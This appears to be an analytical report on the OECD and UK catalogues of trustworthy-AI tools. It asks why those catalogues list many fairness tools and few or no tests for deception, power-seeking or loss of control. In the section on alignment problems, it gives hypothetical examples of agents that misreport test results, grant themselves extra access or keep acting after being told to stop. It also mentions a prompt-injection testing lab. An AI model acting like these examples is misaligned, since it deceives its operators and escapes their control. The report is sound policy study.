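# Which alignment problems have tools in public catalogues of trustworthy AI

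## What the catalogues are and which alignment problems are at issue

Public catalogues of trustworthy AI are searchable lists of tools for building, buying and using artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. Governments and intergovernmental bodies keep them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI, and the British government runs the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques. For example, a company can search either one for a way to check whether a hiring model discriminates.

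Of the twenty newest entries in the OECD catalogue in mid-November 2026, three are dedicated bias tests. FAIRLENS measures fairness in models that handle images and text together, EduFair-Bench checks whether AI tutors teach students of different backgrounds equally well, and the AI Bias Auditing Tool looks for bias in a spreadsheet. None of the twenty is a dedicated test of whether a model deceives its users. The closest are TrustEval and TrustLLM, toolkits that score models on truthfulness along with fairness, privacy and several other qualities. Testing for truthfulness is not the same as testing for deception, because a model can get a fact wrong without deceiving anyone.

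Twenty entries are a small sample, but the whole catalogue also leans towards familiar concerns. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found that transparency, fairness and robustness were the most common objectives of the catalogue's tools. To explain this pattern and judge how much we can conclude from it, we first need to know what the lists contain.

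### What counts as a tool

The OECD uses "tool" for "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", including software, staff workshops, guidelines and standards. Its submission form defines a tool more narrowly, as an instrument, method or resource that helps people put the OECD's AI Principles into practice, but the entries follow the broader sense. The catalogue includes published technical standards because the AI Standards Hub, a British partnership, supplies them to the OECD. Entries from the summer of 2026 include an energy rating scheme for AI models and FlowMS, a program that looks for anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings. FlowMS is an application of AI, and it is hard to see how it makes AI more trustworthy.

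The OECD sorts tools into three types.

**Technical tools** work on the AI system itself or on its data. The AI Bias Auditing Tool is a simple case. A user uploads a table of past decisions and picks two columns, one with a sensitive attribute such as sex and one with the outcome, such as whether a bank granted a loan. The tool works out the approval rate for each group and then the demographic parity difference, which is the highest group rate minus the lowest:

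demographic parity difference = max P(approved | group) − min P(approved | group)

If the bank approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A difference of zero would mean equal approval rates. The formula can't determine whether 0.15 is unfair, because the groups may differ in ways that are relevant to the loan, but anyone with the table can compute it.

**Procedural tools** guide an organisation's conduct. One recent entry is a checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data. Its 13 points cover topics such as contracts with AI providers, data transfers and breaches, and each point cites the legal article it is based on.

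**Educational tools** train or inform people. A Greek entry from June 2026 is a practical guide that teaches citizens and professionals with no technical background to write good prompts and use AI responsibly. Educational tools are the least common of the three types, according to Papademas and colleagues. An entry can belong to more than one type. TrustedMCP, a directory that grades the security of the connectors linking AI agents to outside data, is both technical and educational.

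The British portfolio uses a narrower idea, AI assurance. In DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria. The criteria may come from regulation, standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. A general course on AI is therefore a tool in the OECD's sense, though on its own it assures nothing about any particular system. DSIT gives eight examples of assurance techniques:

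- impact assessment, before a system is in use
- impact evaluation, afterwards
- bias audit
- compliance audit
- certification
- conformity assessment
- performance testing
- formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish that a system satisfies a requirement

Only the bias audit is named after a particular harm. The other seven are general methods, and an assessor could in principle apply several of them to deception if there were criteria for what a system must and must not do.

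### Where the catalogues came from and how large they are

The OECD catalogue grew out of the OECD AI Principles of 2019. *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* explains that, under these Principles, a trustworthy AI system should be safe and secure, be transparent, support accountability, uphold human-centred values and contribute to inclusive growth. The Principles do not list deception or loss of control separately, though "safety" could cover both.

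Principles that general give developers little guidance on what to do, so an OECD working group looked for practical methods. It surveyed people who design and run AI systems and drew the three types of tool from more than 75 responses. The OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021) presents the resulting framework for comparing tools. The framework describes each tool along seven dimensions, including its origin, its type, the stage of development it applies to, the principles it serves and the resources a user needs. The working group did not design it to judge how good a tool is.

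The group tried the framework on four tools: LinkedIn's toolkit for reducing bias, an ethics certification programme from the engineering association IEEE, a Danish government game that teaches businesses about responsible AI, and a Norwegian trade-union project on AI in the workplace. A bias toolkit was therefore among the examples from the start. This is weak evidence of any preference, since there were only four tools and they were chosen for their variety, but it does show what the group considered a typical tool.

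The OECD opened the catalogue in March 2023. By the end of the year it held 700 tools and more than 100 metrics, according to *2023*, the OECD's review of that year's work. The latest dated count is from Papademas and colleagues, who found 938 tools on 17 July 2025, including 24 trust or quality marks (schemes that certify an AI system or the organisation behind it). The number of tools thus grew by about a third in a year and a half, net of the initiatives the OECD removes after two years without an update.

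Britain followed on 7 June 2023, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then part of DSIT, published its portfolio of AI assurance techniques. CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) explains that companies had told its researchers they wanted to check their AI systems but often did not know what techniques existed or how to apply them. The portfolio therefore collects case studies of assurance in use. It opened with 14, according to the law firm Burges Salmon in *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, and had 72 by the update that the lawyer Tom Whittaker describes in *AI assurance techniques*. In November 2026 the government's index page for the portfolio, *Document type*, showed 75. Three of the ten example titles on that page are bias audits or bias assessments, including one for New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

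Most of the OECD catalogue's 938 entries are tools, while Britain's 75 are accounts of somebody applying a technique, so the two totals count different things. Adding them could also count some case studies twice, because DSIT planned for the OECD catalogue to feature the British ones as well.

Two other public collections are relevant but are not quite catalogues in this sense. Singapore's AI Verify is a software toolkit that companies use to run technical tests on their own systems and check their own procedures. The Ministry of Communications and Information announced it in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an online Resource Center of standards, measurement methods, metrics and data sets. NIST's *About the Center* links this collection to the agency's AI Risk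 Management Framework.

Singapore's later guidance has a similar emphasis to the catalogues. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. The kit covers five common risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts crafted to make a model misbehave. An application could do well on all five and still misreport its actions to the people who run it.

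### Deception, power-seeking, AI autonomy and loss of control

An alignment problem is a way in which an AI system may come to pursue something other than what its developers or users intend. (The OECD's framework also has a heading for "alignment", but there the word means the fit between a tool and a set of principles.) Alignment problems overlap somewhat with fairness problems, since a lending model that turns down qualified women is also doing something its developers probably did not intend. But such a model has usually picked up a pattern from old data, and its behaviour can be explained without supposing that it is working towards an aim of its own. The concerns below matter most for systems that plan and act.

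**Deception** is when an AI system leads people to believe something false, including about its own actions or aims. For example, an AI assistant asked to fix a bug and run the tests might skip the tests and report that they all passed. A benchmark of general knowledge would not catch this, because the false statement is about what the assistant itself did.

**Power-seeking** is when an AI system acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs, or resists correction. For example, an AI office assistant asked to book one meeting room might give itself administrator rights over every calendar in the company and keep them afterwards. The extra access is a warning sign even if no harm follows, but an assessor can recognise it only after establishing what the task required.

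**AI autonomy** is an AI system's capacity to act for long periods without human direction. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence* describes agents capable of "autonomous decision-making with limited human supervision". For example, an agent that works through a shop's refund backlog over a weekend, with nobody approving each payment, has considerable autonomy. Unlike deception, autonomy is not a fault in itself, and many customers pay for it. The concern is that it leaves people less time to step in before a mistake does damage, a point from the International AI Safety Report summarized in the law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. AI autonomy is also distinct from human autonomy, a person's freedom to decide for themselves, which a pushy shopping assistant might undermine even if it isn't autonomous.

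**Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI purchasing agent might keep ordering stock after the manager has told it to stop. When the manager cancels its password, it continues ordering from accounts it opened earlier.

Whether the purchasing agent counts as a case of loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the manager's trouble fits that description. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a much stricter definition. Its 2025 edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control. The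 2026 edition, in the wording that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. A manager who can call the bank and block the payments has not lost control in that sense.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries for a common, clear and actionable definition of loss of control, but found too little support for one. A bias tool can start by subtracting one figure in a table from another. Without an agreed definition, anyone who wants to list a test for loss of control first has to decide whether it should detect an AI purchasing agent that resists correction or a catastrophe.

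Of the four concerns, deception and power-seeking are behaviours, AI autonomy is a capacity, and loss of control is an outcome. The EU Code lists deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control, along with self-replication and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own. An assessor may therefore learn something about loss of control from a test for deception, even if nobody classifies the test under loss of control.

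### Entries are not effort, use or protection

The number of entries is a poor measure of effort, so a long list of fairness tools and a short list of deception tools do not necessarily show where the work has gone. TrustLLM, from an international research team, uses more than 30 datasets and ranks 16 leading models. It has one entry, as does the AI Bias Auditing Tool, a Python program for beginners that takes its central measure from an existing software library. GovAI, the Australian government's AI platform, has two entries, one for its training environment and one for its technical services.

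Research can also go on without producing anything a catalogue would list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk, next to sections on evaluating systems and on secure facilities for those evaluations. A list of priorities shows what its contributors want done, not how much money or time has been spent. Still, it is evidence against the idea that nobody cares about a topic missing from the catalogues.

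A catalogue listing shows that a tool exists but doesn't measure its **use**. The OECD invites people to send in accounts of their experience with the tools, and the British portfolio consists of such accounts, but neither is a survey of how many organisations use each tool. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) mapped 390 tools in a related group, those for auditing AI, and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but in practice these often fell short of what auditors needed to hold anyone accountable.

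**Protection** means a lower chance that the harm occurs, and it is hard to judge from the number of entries. Some entries do not test anything. The AI Charter of CREST, a cybersecurity body, is a voluntary commitment to a set of principles, but it adds as much to the total as a working benchmark. Even real tests have limits, and the Singaporean ministry said at the launch of AI Verify that putting a system through its toolkit does not guarantee that the system is free of risks or biases. A shortage of entries is just as hard to interpret, because a company may run the relevant test itself and publish no tool. In June 2026 the OECD catalogue added an entry for Nova Premier, an Amazon model that the company had evaluated under its own safety framework. The risks it evaluated included automated AI research and development, which is close to one of the EU Code's sources of loss of control. However,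 the entry describes a model that Amazon has assessed and does not provide a test to run on other models.

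## How a tool is admitted and labelled

Tools usually enter the OECD catalogue when somebody submits them or a program finds them on GitHub, the website where developers store and share code. The route matters for alignment problems because people can submit little-known tools, while the program collects only popular ones.

### Submitting a tool to the OECD

Submission takes little work. The OECD's form includes fields for a description of up to 80 words, a set of labels, an email address, the submitter's relation to the tool and at least one link, which can be to a Slack workspace. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, reviews the entry before publishing it. When the OECD planned the database in 2021, it expected the organisations that create tools to submit them. It now also accepts submissions from third parties, so a researcher could in principle submit every deception test in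 the literature.

The OECD does not make clear what its review involves. It says the Secretariat vets submissions for "accuracy and objectivity", but the disclaimer at the foot of the same page describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". In separate disclosures, the OECD adds that it and its partners "do not independently verify" what third parties write. These statements are compatible if the Secretariat checks the text of the form but nobody at the OECD tries out the tool, which seems the most likely reading.

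The entries vary in objectivity. The OECD lists one product for adjusting the behaviour of language models with the promise of "unprecedented control over LLM outputs", which is hard to reconcile with a check for objectivity. The newest descriptions are more restrained, and several include the tool's limits. For example, according to the OECD's entry, xsoft comply, a Korean record-keeping kit, is at an early stage and does not certify compliance. The review may have become stricter, or these submitters may have been more modest.

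Submitters also fill in the labels. The framework behind the catalogue has a field for grading a tool's relevance to each principle, so a tool can have several labels. In the OECD's 2021 paper, representatives of the organisations that made the seven example tools graded them, and rated five as highly relevant to human-centred values and to accountability. Makers know their tools well, but they also have a reason to claim as many principles as they plausibly can.

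Fairness was already prominent among the tools that shaped the framework. Of the submissions to the working group's survey, 60% concerned human-centred values and fairness, while 40% concerned robustness, security and safety, though a submission could count towards more than one principle. Just over half of all submissions came from the private sector.

### Automatic retrieval from GitHub

The second route uses a program to retrieve only popular AI-related repositories (collections of code) from GitHub, classify them and submit them as technical tools. The program measures popularity by stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and forks, which are copies that other users make to work on the code.

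The OECD gives two different popularity cut-offs on the same page. Its description of technical tools sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, which would admit the top 1% of repositories. Its description of the automatic process sets it at the 90th percentile "for each AI principle", which would admit the top 10%. One figure may be left over from an earlier version of the process, but the OECD dates neither.

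ChatGPT then fills in several of the labels, including the AI principles, the purpose and the intended users. The OECD mentions a later review "to ensure data quality" but doesn't say who carries it out or how often ChatGPT gets a label wrong. The error rate may not matter much for alignment problems, because even a perfect annotator could choose only from the existing principles.

The catalogue also collects metrics, which are formulas for measuring some quality of an AI system. Anyone can submit one. The OECD also describes an automatic process that takes metrics from Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and ranked models on benchmarks. According to Coursera, that website shut down in July 2025, although its data remains public. CodeSOTA, a website that offers itself as a successor, adds in *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* that nobody maintains the old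 interface that let other programs query the database.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has since added a feed of popular papers with links to their code, but it is unclear whether the OECD uses it. In July 2026, a year after Papers with Code shut down, the OECD's explanation still named that site and mentioned no replacement. Unless the OECD has switched sources without updating its explanation, metrics from papers published after the shutdown can enter the catalogue only if somebody submits them.

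### Removal after two years

Organisations get reminders before their entries reach the two-year limit without an update. The OECD encourages updates through what it calls a biannual review, with help from business, trade-union and civil-society bodies. Under the slightly more lenient 2021 plan, a reply from the organisation would have been enough to keep its entry.

The rule removes abandoned projects, but it suits companies better than research teams. A company that sells a bias audit has staff who can keep its entry current. A university team might publish a deception benchmark and move on when its grant ends, and the catalogue could then drop the benchmark even if it still worked.

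The reviews do not catch every duplicate. The OECD has two entries for Inspect, the British government's open-source software for building and running tests of language models. One lists the developer as the AI Security Institute, and the other uses its former name, the AI Safety Institute. Anyone counting entries would count the software twice.

### The British portfolio

An organisation that has used an assurance technique can submit it to DSIT's portfolio by writing a case study and emailing it to the department, as no entries are added automatically. CDEI put together the first batch with techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and then invited submissions from all sectors. Scott's *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques* also invited submissions from people who work on AI standards, and announced a second batch for that September.

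The department maps each case study to the principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, unlike the OECD, which leaves the first draft of the labels to submitters or ChatGPT. The write-ups can also describe drawbacks. For example, the limitations section of The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that the method depends on suppliers, who may be reluctant to tell a government customer everything about their system.

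One of the stated aims of the OECD, a partner of the portfolio, is to help governments find gaps in the supply of assurance services. Volunteered case studies are not well suited to this, because to submit one a firm needs a technique it has already used and an account it is willing to publish. It also has little reason to write up a test that embarrassed a client.

Like the OECD, DSIT makes clear that including a case study is not a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation.

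### What a vendor gains from a listing

A listing can still be useful in marketing. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and referred to them as "the approved tools". Holistic AI named five:

- a governance, risk and compliance platform
- bias audits, including for New York City's law on automated hiring tools
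- made-to-order audits of AI risks
- guides to reducing common AI risks
- an open-source software library

The announcement ended with an invitation to get in touch. In March 2024, Holistic AI (2024) also issued a press release about its place in the catalogue, which it called a "one-stop shop for robust solutions". The press contact was the company's vice president of marketing.

The OECD accepted the submissions, but a customer could easily take "approved" to mean that it had examined the products and found them good, which the OECD's disclosures rule out. The company only had to fill in some forms to put the OECD's name beside its own. It advertised the listing twice, but neither announcement contains evidence that the listing led to sales.

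This incentive favours products that firms already sell. It also means one company can add several entries on related subjects. The OECD's *Holistic AI Open Source Library* entry describes techniques for measuring and reducing bias, with coverage of other risks planned, so at least two of the five products deal with bias. Similarly, three of the ten example titles on the British portfolio's government index page, *Document type*, belong to one company, FairNow. Academics also benefit from publicity, but they get it mostly from papers and citations, and a catalogue entry adds little to either.

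### Four sets of labels

Once a catalogue admits a tool, the tool's labels determine who will find it. The OECD and DSIT label entries by principle. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has a comparable list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements in 2019. The table matches the four lists by subject.

| Subject | OECD | UK | NIST | European Commission |
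|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Privacy | Part of human-centred values | No separate label | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Openness | Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
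| Safety and security | Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness | Safe; secure and resilient; valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability and governance; contestability and redress | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight (borrowed from the Commission) | No separate label | No separate label | Human agency and oversight |
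| Wider society | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate label | No separate label | Societal and environmental well-being |

All four lists include fairness, and none includes deception or power-seeking. Only two have a separate label for human control. One is the OECD's framework, whose working group took the label "human agency and oversight" from the Commission's list "for completeness", after the makers of the example tools had finished categorising them.

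The OECD revised its Principles in May 2024. The principle on robustness, security and safety now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is close to the idea of keeping control of AI systems, and a tool that checks whether an agent obeys a stop command would directly serve the revised principle. But the revision kept the number of principles at five, and such a tool would still go under the same broad heading as before. The revised text does not mention AI systems that deceive their operators or seek power.

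### Where alignment problems would go

We can see what the labels leave out by trying to file four problems under them: deception, power-seeking, self-replication (an AI system copying itself to other computers) and evading oversight (an AI system escaping monitoring, for example by switching off a log).

Two careful annotators could give the same test different labels. For example, a **deception** test might give a coding agent a task it cannot finish and check whether the agent admits the failure in its final report. "Transparency" looks like the natural label in all four lists, but under the OECD's principle, the people who develop or operate a system should provide the information about it. A company could publish everything it knows about its agent, and the agent could still lie about the task. The safety label also fits, since a lying agent is not functioning properly.

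A test for **power-seeking** might leave an administrator's password within reach of an agent that needs access to only one folder. An annotator using the OECD, UK or NIST list would label the test as safety or security, while one using the Commission's list might prefer human agency and oversight. Security tools usually deal with outsiders trying to get in, whereas this test concerns an agent whose operator has already given it access to the system.

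A tool for **self-replication** would be the easiest to label, because every list has a safety or security label that would cover it. It would also be the hardest to find again, because those labels cover very different tools. The OECD's version, for example, also covers IBM's Adversarial Robustness toolkit, which tests whether attackers can fool a model by tampering with its inputs.

The Commission's list and the OECD's borrowed label both cover the problem of **evading oversight** well. An annotator using the British list would have to choose between safety and accountability, and one using NIST's would face a similar choice.

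So the lists have a place for all four problems. Their main omission is the source of the danger. A jailbreak, in which a person writes a prompt to get past a model's safeguards, can have the same label as an agent that takes a password on its own initiative, although the two call for different tests and remedies. The labels also do not separate capability from propensity, so a test that finds a model can copy itself would look the same in a search by principle as one that finds it tends to.

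Descriptions and free-text tags could make up for some of this, but they are unreliable, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the catalogue has no relevant tools. One of the two Inspect entries mentions testing a model's "autonomous capabilities", yet neither has a tag for autonomy, deception or loss of control. The OECD also lists an unofficial checklist for AI agents whose ten risks include "rogue agents" and "goal hijack". A search of the descriptions for "rogue" would find it, but not one for "loss of control".

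### Two meanings of "autonomy"

A search for "autonomy", by contrast, can return tools that don't address AI autonomy, because the OECD's Principles use the word for a human value. *OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a summary of the original text, lists it with freedom and dignity under human-centred values. A tool that protects autonomy in this sense might check whether an app lets people refuse a recommendation.

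The German *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out criteria for assessing AI applications along six dimensions. One of these, "autonomy and control", covers both meanings. Poretschkin and colleagues call the guideline an "AI assessment catalog", but it is a manual for assessors, not a searchable list of tools.

For that dimension, an assessor first asks how much autonomy is appropriate for the AI application, on a scale from a person "in the loop" (taking part in decisions) to a person "out of the loop" (taking no part). The assessor then asks whether the application supports its users properly and leaves them enough freedom. One of the dimension's two risk areas covers both meanings, since it includes limits on the user's autonomy and inappropriate autonomy of the application.

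Treating AI autonomy and the loss of human autonomy together makes sense because when a program takes over a decision, a person often loses it. A hospital system that books treatments without asking has more autonomy than one that suggests dates, and its patients have less say. But the two don't always occur together, as in the earlier example of the pushy shopping assistant.

The combined heading works for an assessor examining a single application, because the guideline lists separate criteria under it. In a catalogue, the label "autonomy" alone would be much less useful. The number of tools with that label could rise because developers had built better consent screens, and a reader might mistake the increase for progress in testing autonomous agents.

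### Schemes that name the risk

Some other public schemes start from risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). It classifies each risk by its cause and its effects.

The classification by cause records much of what the principles leave out. MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes fields for whether an AI system or a human caused the risk, whether the risk was intentional (an expected outcome of pursuing a goal), and whether it occurred before or after deployment. A jailbreak would be human, intentional and after deployment. An agent that takes an administrator's password because this helps it finish its task would be AI, intentional and after deployment. The principle "robustness, security and safety" covers both cases without recording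 whether a human or an AI was the cause.

The classification by effect also has categories for alignment problems. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists "AI systems pursuing unintended goals" as an emerging risk. The repository's domain for the safety and failures of AI systems has separate categories for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous capabilities, and AI that is merely unreliable. These categories are finer than those in any of the four lists of principles, although deception, power-seeking and self-replication would still not have separate categories.

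The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. According to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, developers who sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code's list of possible sources of risk also separates capabilities from propensities. The capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight and self-replicating, while the propensities include power-seeking and a tendency to use capabilities such as deception in harmful ways.

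The Code and the catalogues have different readers, which probably explains part of the contrast. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The OECD and DSIT write for anyone who builds, buys or uses AI, and a bank looking for a fraud detector has little use for a self-replication filter. Principles also go out of date more slowly than lists of risks. Still, the OECD could keep its principles and add a field for the risk a tool addresses, perhaps with MIT's categories as the options.

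### How a label can keep a tool out

Labels also affect admission, because the OECD's automatic process applies the 90th-percentile cut-off separately to each principle. It therefore compares a repository with others that have the same label.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose GitHub has 2,000 repositories that the program files under robustness, security and safety. Twenty of them test for deception, and they are little known, so even the most popular has only 40 stars. (To keep things simple, ignore forks.) The program admits the most popular tenth:

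2,000 × 0.10 = 200 repositories

If the 200th most popular repository has 300 stars, the catalogue admits none of the deception tests. A visitor who finds 200 tools under the label might conclude that nobody has written a test for deception.

If deception had its own label, the program would rank the same 20 repositories only against each other. It would admit the top tenth, 20 × 0.10 = 2, including the one with 40 stars, even though the tests had not changed.

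The stricter cut-off, at the 99th percentile, would change this result. The large group would have 20 places and the group of 20 would have 0.2 of a place, which might well mean none. A separate label would then help only if the OECD also set a minimum number of tools for each label.

Even if the 20 deception tests were as popular as the other repositories, all of them could miss a popularity cutoff by chance. We would expect two to be in the top tenth, but the probability that none was would be about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Under the 99th-percentile rule, the probability that none qualified would be about 82%.

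More research wouldn't necessarily help either. If researchers wrote another 100 deception tests, all with fewer than 40 stars, the group would grow to 2,100 repositories and the program would admit 210. The ten extra places would go to the next most popular tools, which are about other subjects, so the catalogue would gain no deception tests.

Real deception tests may be more popular than the invented ones, but there is some reason to expect them to get fewer stars than bias tests. Many organisations need to check a hiring or lending model for bias, while only a few companies train the most capable models. A test written for those companies can get few stars even if it is important to them.

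The cut-off matters less if most tools arrive through the form, but the OECD's descriptions leave it unclear whether they do. The OECD discloses that third parties submitted most of the catalogue's contents, but it also describes most of the technical tools as highly popular GitHub projects. The form has no popularity requirement, and the beginner's bias tool from the previous section was probably submitted through it. A developer could also use the form to submit a deception test with 40 stars, so if the test is missing, one possible reason is that nobody submitted it.

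## How many listed tools address each risk

Fairness ranks at or near the top in both published counts of tools for trustworthy AI. Privacy may be equally prominent, but the evidence for that is weaker. The more detailed count has no category for deception or power-seeking.

### RAND's inventory of 233 tools

That count comes from RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, a study of American and British tools that the British Embassy in Washington commissioned. By mid-January 2024, Gunashekar, van Soest and colleagues (2024) had listed 233 tools and sorted them using the OECD's categories. They gave totals for three subjects:

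| Subject | Tools | Share of the 233 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 93 | 40% |
| Accountability | 74 | 32% |
| Sustainability | 16 | 7% |

A tool could have several labels, so adding these figures may count some tools more than once. If no tool had both the fairness and accountability labels, the two most common, then 93 + 74 = 167 tools (72%) addressed at least one of these risks. If every accountability tool also addressed fairness, only 93 (40%) did. Between 66 and 140 tools therefore had neither label, and the published totals are not enough to give a narrower range.

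The study used twelve categories, two of them about transparency. Privacy and data governance has its own category, as does safety. Robustness shares one with "digital society", which is probably a mistake for "digital security". The researchers gave no totals for any of these, but a reader could count them in the accompanying spreadsheet, which records each tool's objective. There is no category for deception, power-seeking or AI autonomy, although Gunashekar and colleagues list deception among the potential harms of AI in their introduction, along with bias, discrimination and manipulation.

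The catalogues were among the study's main sources, so it is not independent evidence of what they contain. The researchers searched the OECD catalogue, the British portfolio and toolkits from technology companies such as IBM and Microsoft, then added tools they found through Google. They also asked 64 experts for examples and got ten responses. The project took about eight weeks, and the researchers warned that their list was not exhaustive.

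The listed tools also varied a lot in scope. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is a toolkit with metrics for testing bias and algorithms for reducing it. Rolls-Royce's Aletheia framework covers 32 facets of social impact, trust, transparency and governance. We can infer little from a label about how much of such a broad framework concerns the labelled subject. Almost a third of the listed tools, 75 in all, were still under development.

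The OECD catalogue was still short of sustainability tools when Papademas and colleagues studied it in 2025. They warned that efforts to make AI ethical might be focusing too narrowly on algorithmic fairness and individual rights. The shortage of sustainability tools appears in both studies because sustainability has a label. A count by label can't show a shortage of deception tests, because deception has no label.

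### Current totals

We did not compare RAND's figures with the current catalogues because neither the OECD nor DSIT publishes the totals needed. The front page of the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* shows the newest entries but not how many tools address each objective.

A total by objective might not be reliable. Of the twenty entries on that page in mid-November 2026, only three had a field for objectives: TrustEval, TrustLLM and a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. FAIRLENS and EduFair-Bench had none, although both are fairness tests. If their objectives are also missing from the underlying database, a search for tools with a fairness objective would miss them.

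Visitors to the British portfolio can filter it by principle, but DSIT does not publish a total for each one. Even if it did, there would be no figure for privacy, which has no separate label. Visitors can also filter by technique, using a list that has a box for bias audits but none for deception tests, which can only be found by reading the case studies.

*Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, separates existing tests from recommended ones. It has a taxonomy and catalogue of evaluations for large language models, an annex of frameworks, benchmarks and papers, and a separate section with a recommended baseline. Counting the entries in the annex would give an idea of what researchers have published, while counting those in the baseline would show what the foundation thinks developers should run at a minimum.

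The foundation's later starter kit is closer to a baseline. Its five risks include biased decisions and data leaks but not deception. The list is a judgement about what most application builders should check first, so the omission doesn't mean that no deception test exists.

### Coding the twenty newest OECD entries

There are no official totals, so we made a rough count by reading the descriptions of the twenty entries from mid-November 2026. The table's first column of figures counts each entry once, under its main subject. The second counts it under every subject its description touches on, so an entry can appear in several rows.

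| Subject | Main subject | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Security and attacks | 6 | 8 |
| Accountability, records and compliance | 6 | 10 |
| Fairness | 3 | 6 |
| Several qualities at once | 3 | – |
| Privacy and personal data | 1 | 6 |
| Control of AI agents | 1 | 5 |
| Deception | 0 | 0 |
| Power-seeking | 0 | 0 |

The catalogues list more security tools than we might expect from the claim that most entries address fairness, privacy and accountability. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, for example, hides instructions in documents that a mock support agent retrieves. It tries five attacks on three models, with no defence and with each of four defences, and a script grades the results from the agent's replies and tool logs. Another security entry, NVIDIA's nvTrust, provides cryptographic proof that a graphics processor is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

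Five of the six accountability entries are procedural, such as a dataset that matches obligations under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect. The three fairness entries are all technical.

Some of the coding is debatable. Bernstein, which runs several AI agents at once under rules set in advance, is the only entry mainly about agent control, but it also keeps logs, so it could have gone under accountability. The CREST AI Charter counts towards accountability because its description mentions cybersecurity only as the signatories' profession, but another reader might put it under security. None of the descriptions mentions a test for deception or power-seeking, unless tests of truthfulness count as tests for deception.

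Some listed tools touch on the other two concerns. The AI System Inventory and Agent Register, from the AI Assurance Institute in Ireland, tracks the autonomy levels of a company's agents, and another of the institute's products has a procedure for controlling AI agents. The unofficial checklist for AI agents covers rogue agents. These tools help an organisation record or review its arrangements, but none of their descriptions mentions a test of what an agent does when it could escape control.

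The share of fairness tools depends on how we count. With only the dedicated tests, it is 3 out of 20, or 15%. With every entry that mentions fairness, it doubles to 30%. A third method gives each entry one point and divides it equally among the qualities it covers. TrustEval covers five, TrustLLM six and RAIL-HH-10K, a dataset of harmful and safe responses, eight:

3 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/8 ≈ 3.5 points, or about 17%

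All three figures are well below the 40% in RAND's inventory, but the two collections are too different to show that fairness's share has declined. RAND's study covered two countries, while the twenty entries come from at least ten, including Qatar, India and Korea.

### How much twenty entries can show

Suppose for a moment that the twenty entries were a random sample. If a share *p* of all the tools in the catalogue tested for deception, the probability of drawing none would be:

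P(no deception tests in 20) = (1 − *p*)²⁰

If 14% of the catalogue's tools were deception tests, a random sample of 20 tools would contain none about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). So even a random sample with no deception tests would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%, or about 130 tools if the catalogue still had the 938 it had in July 2025.

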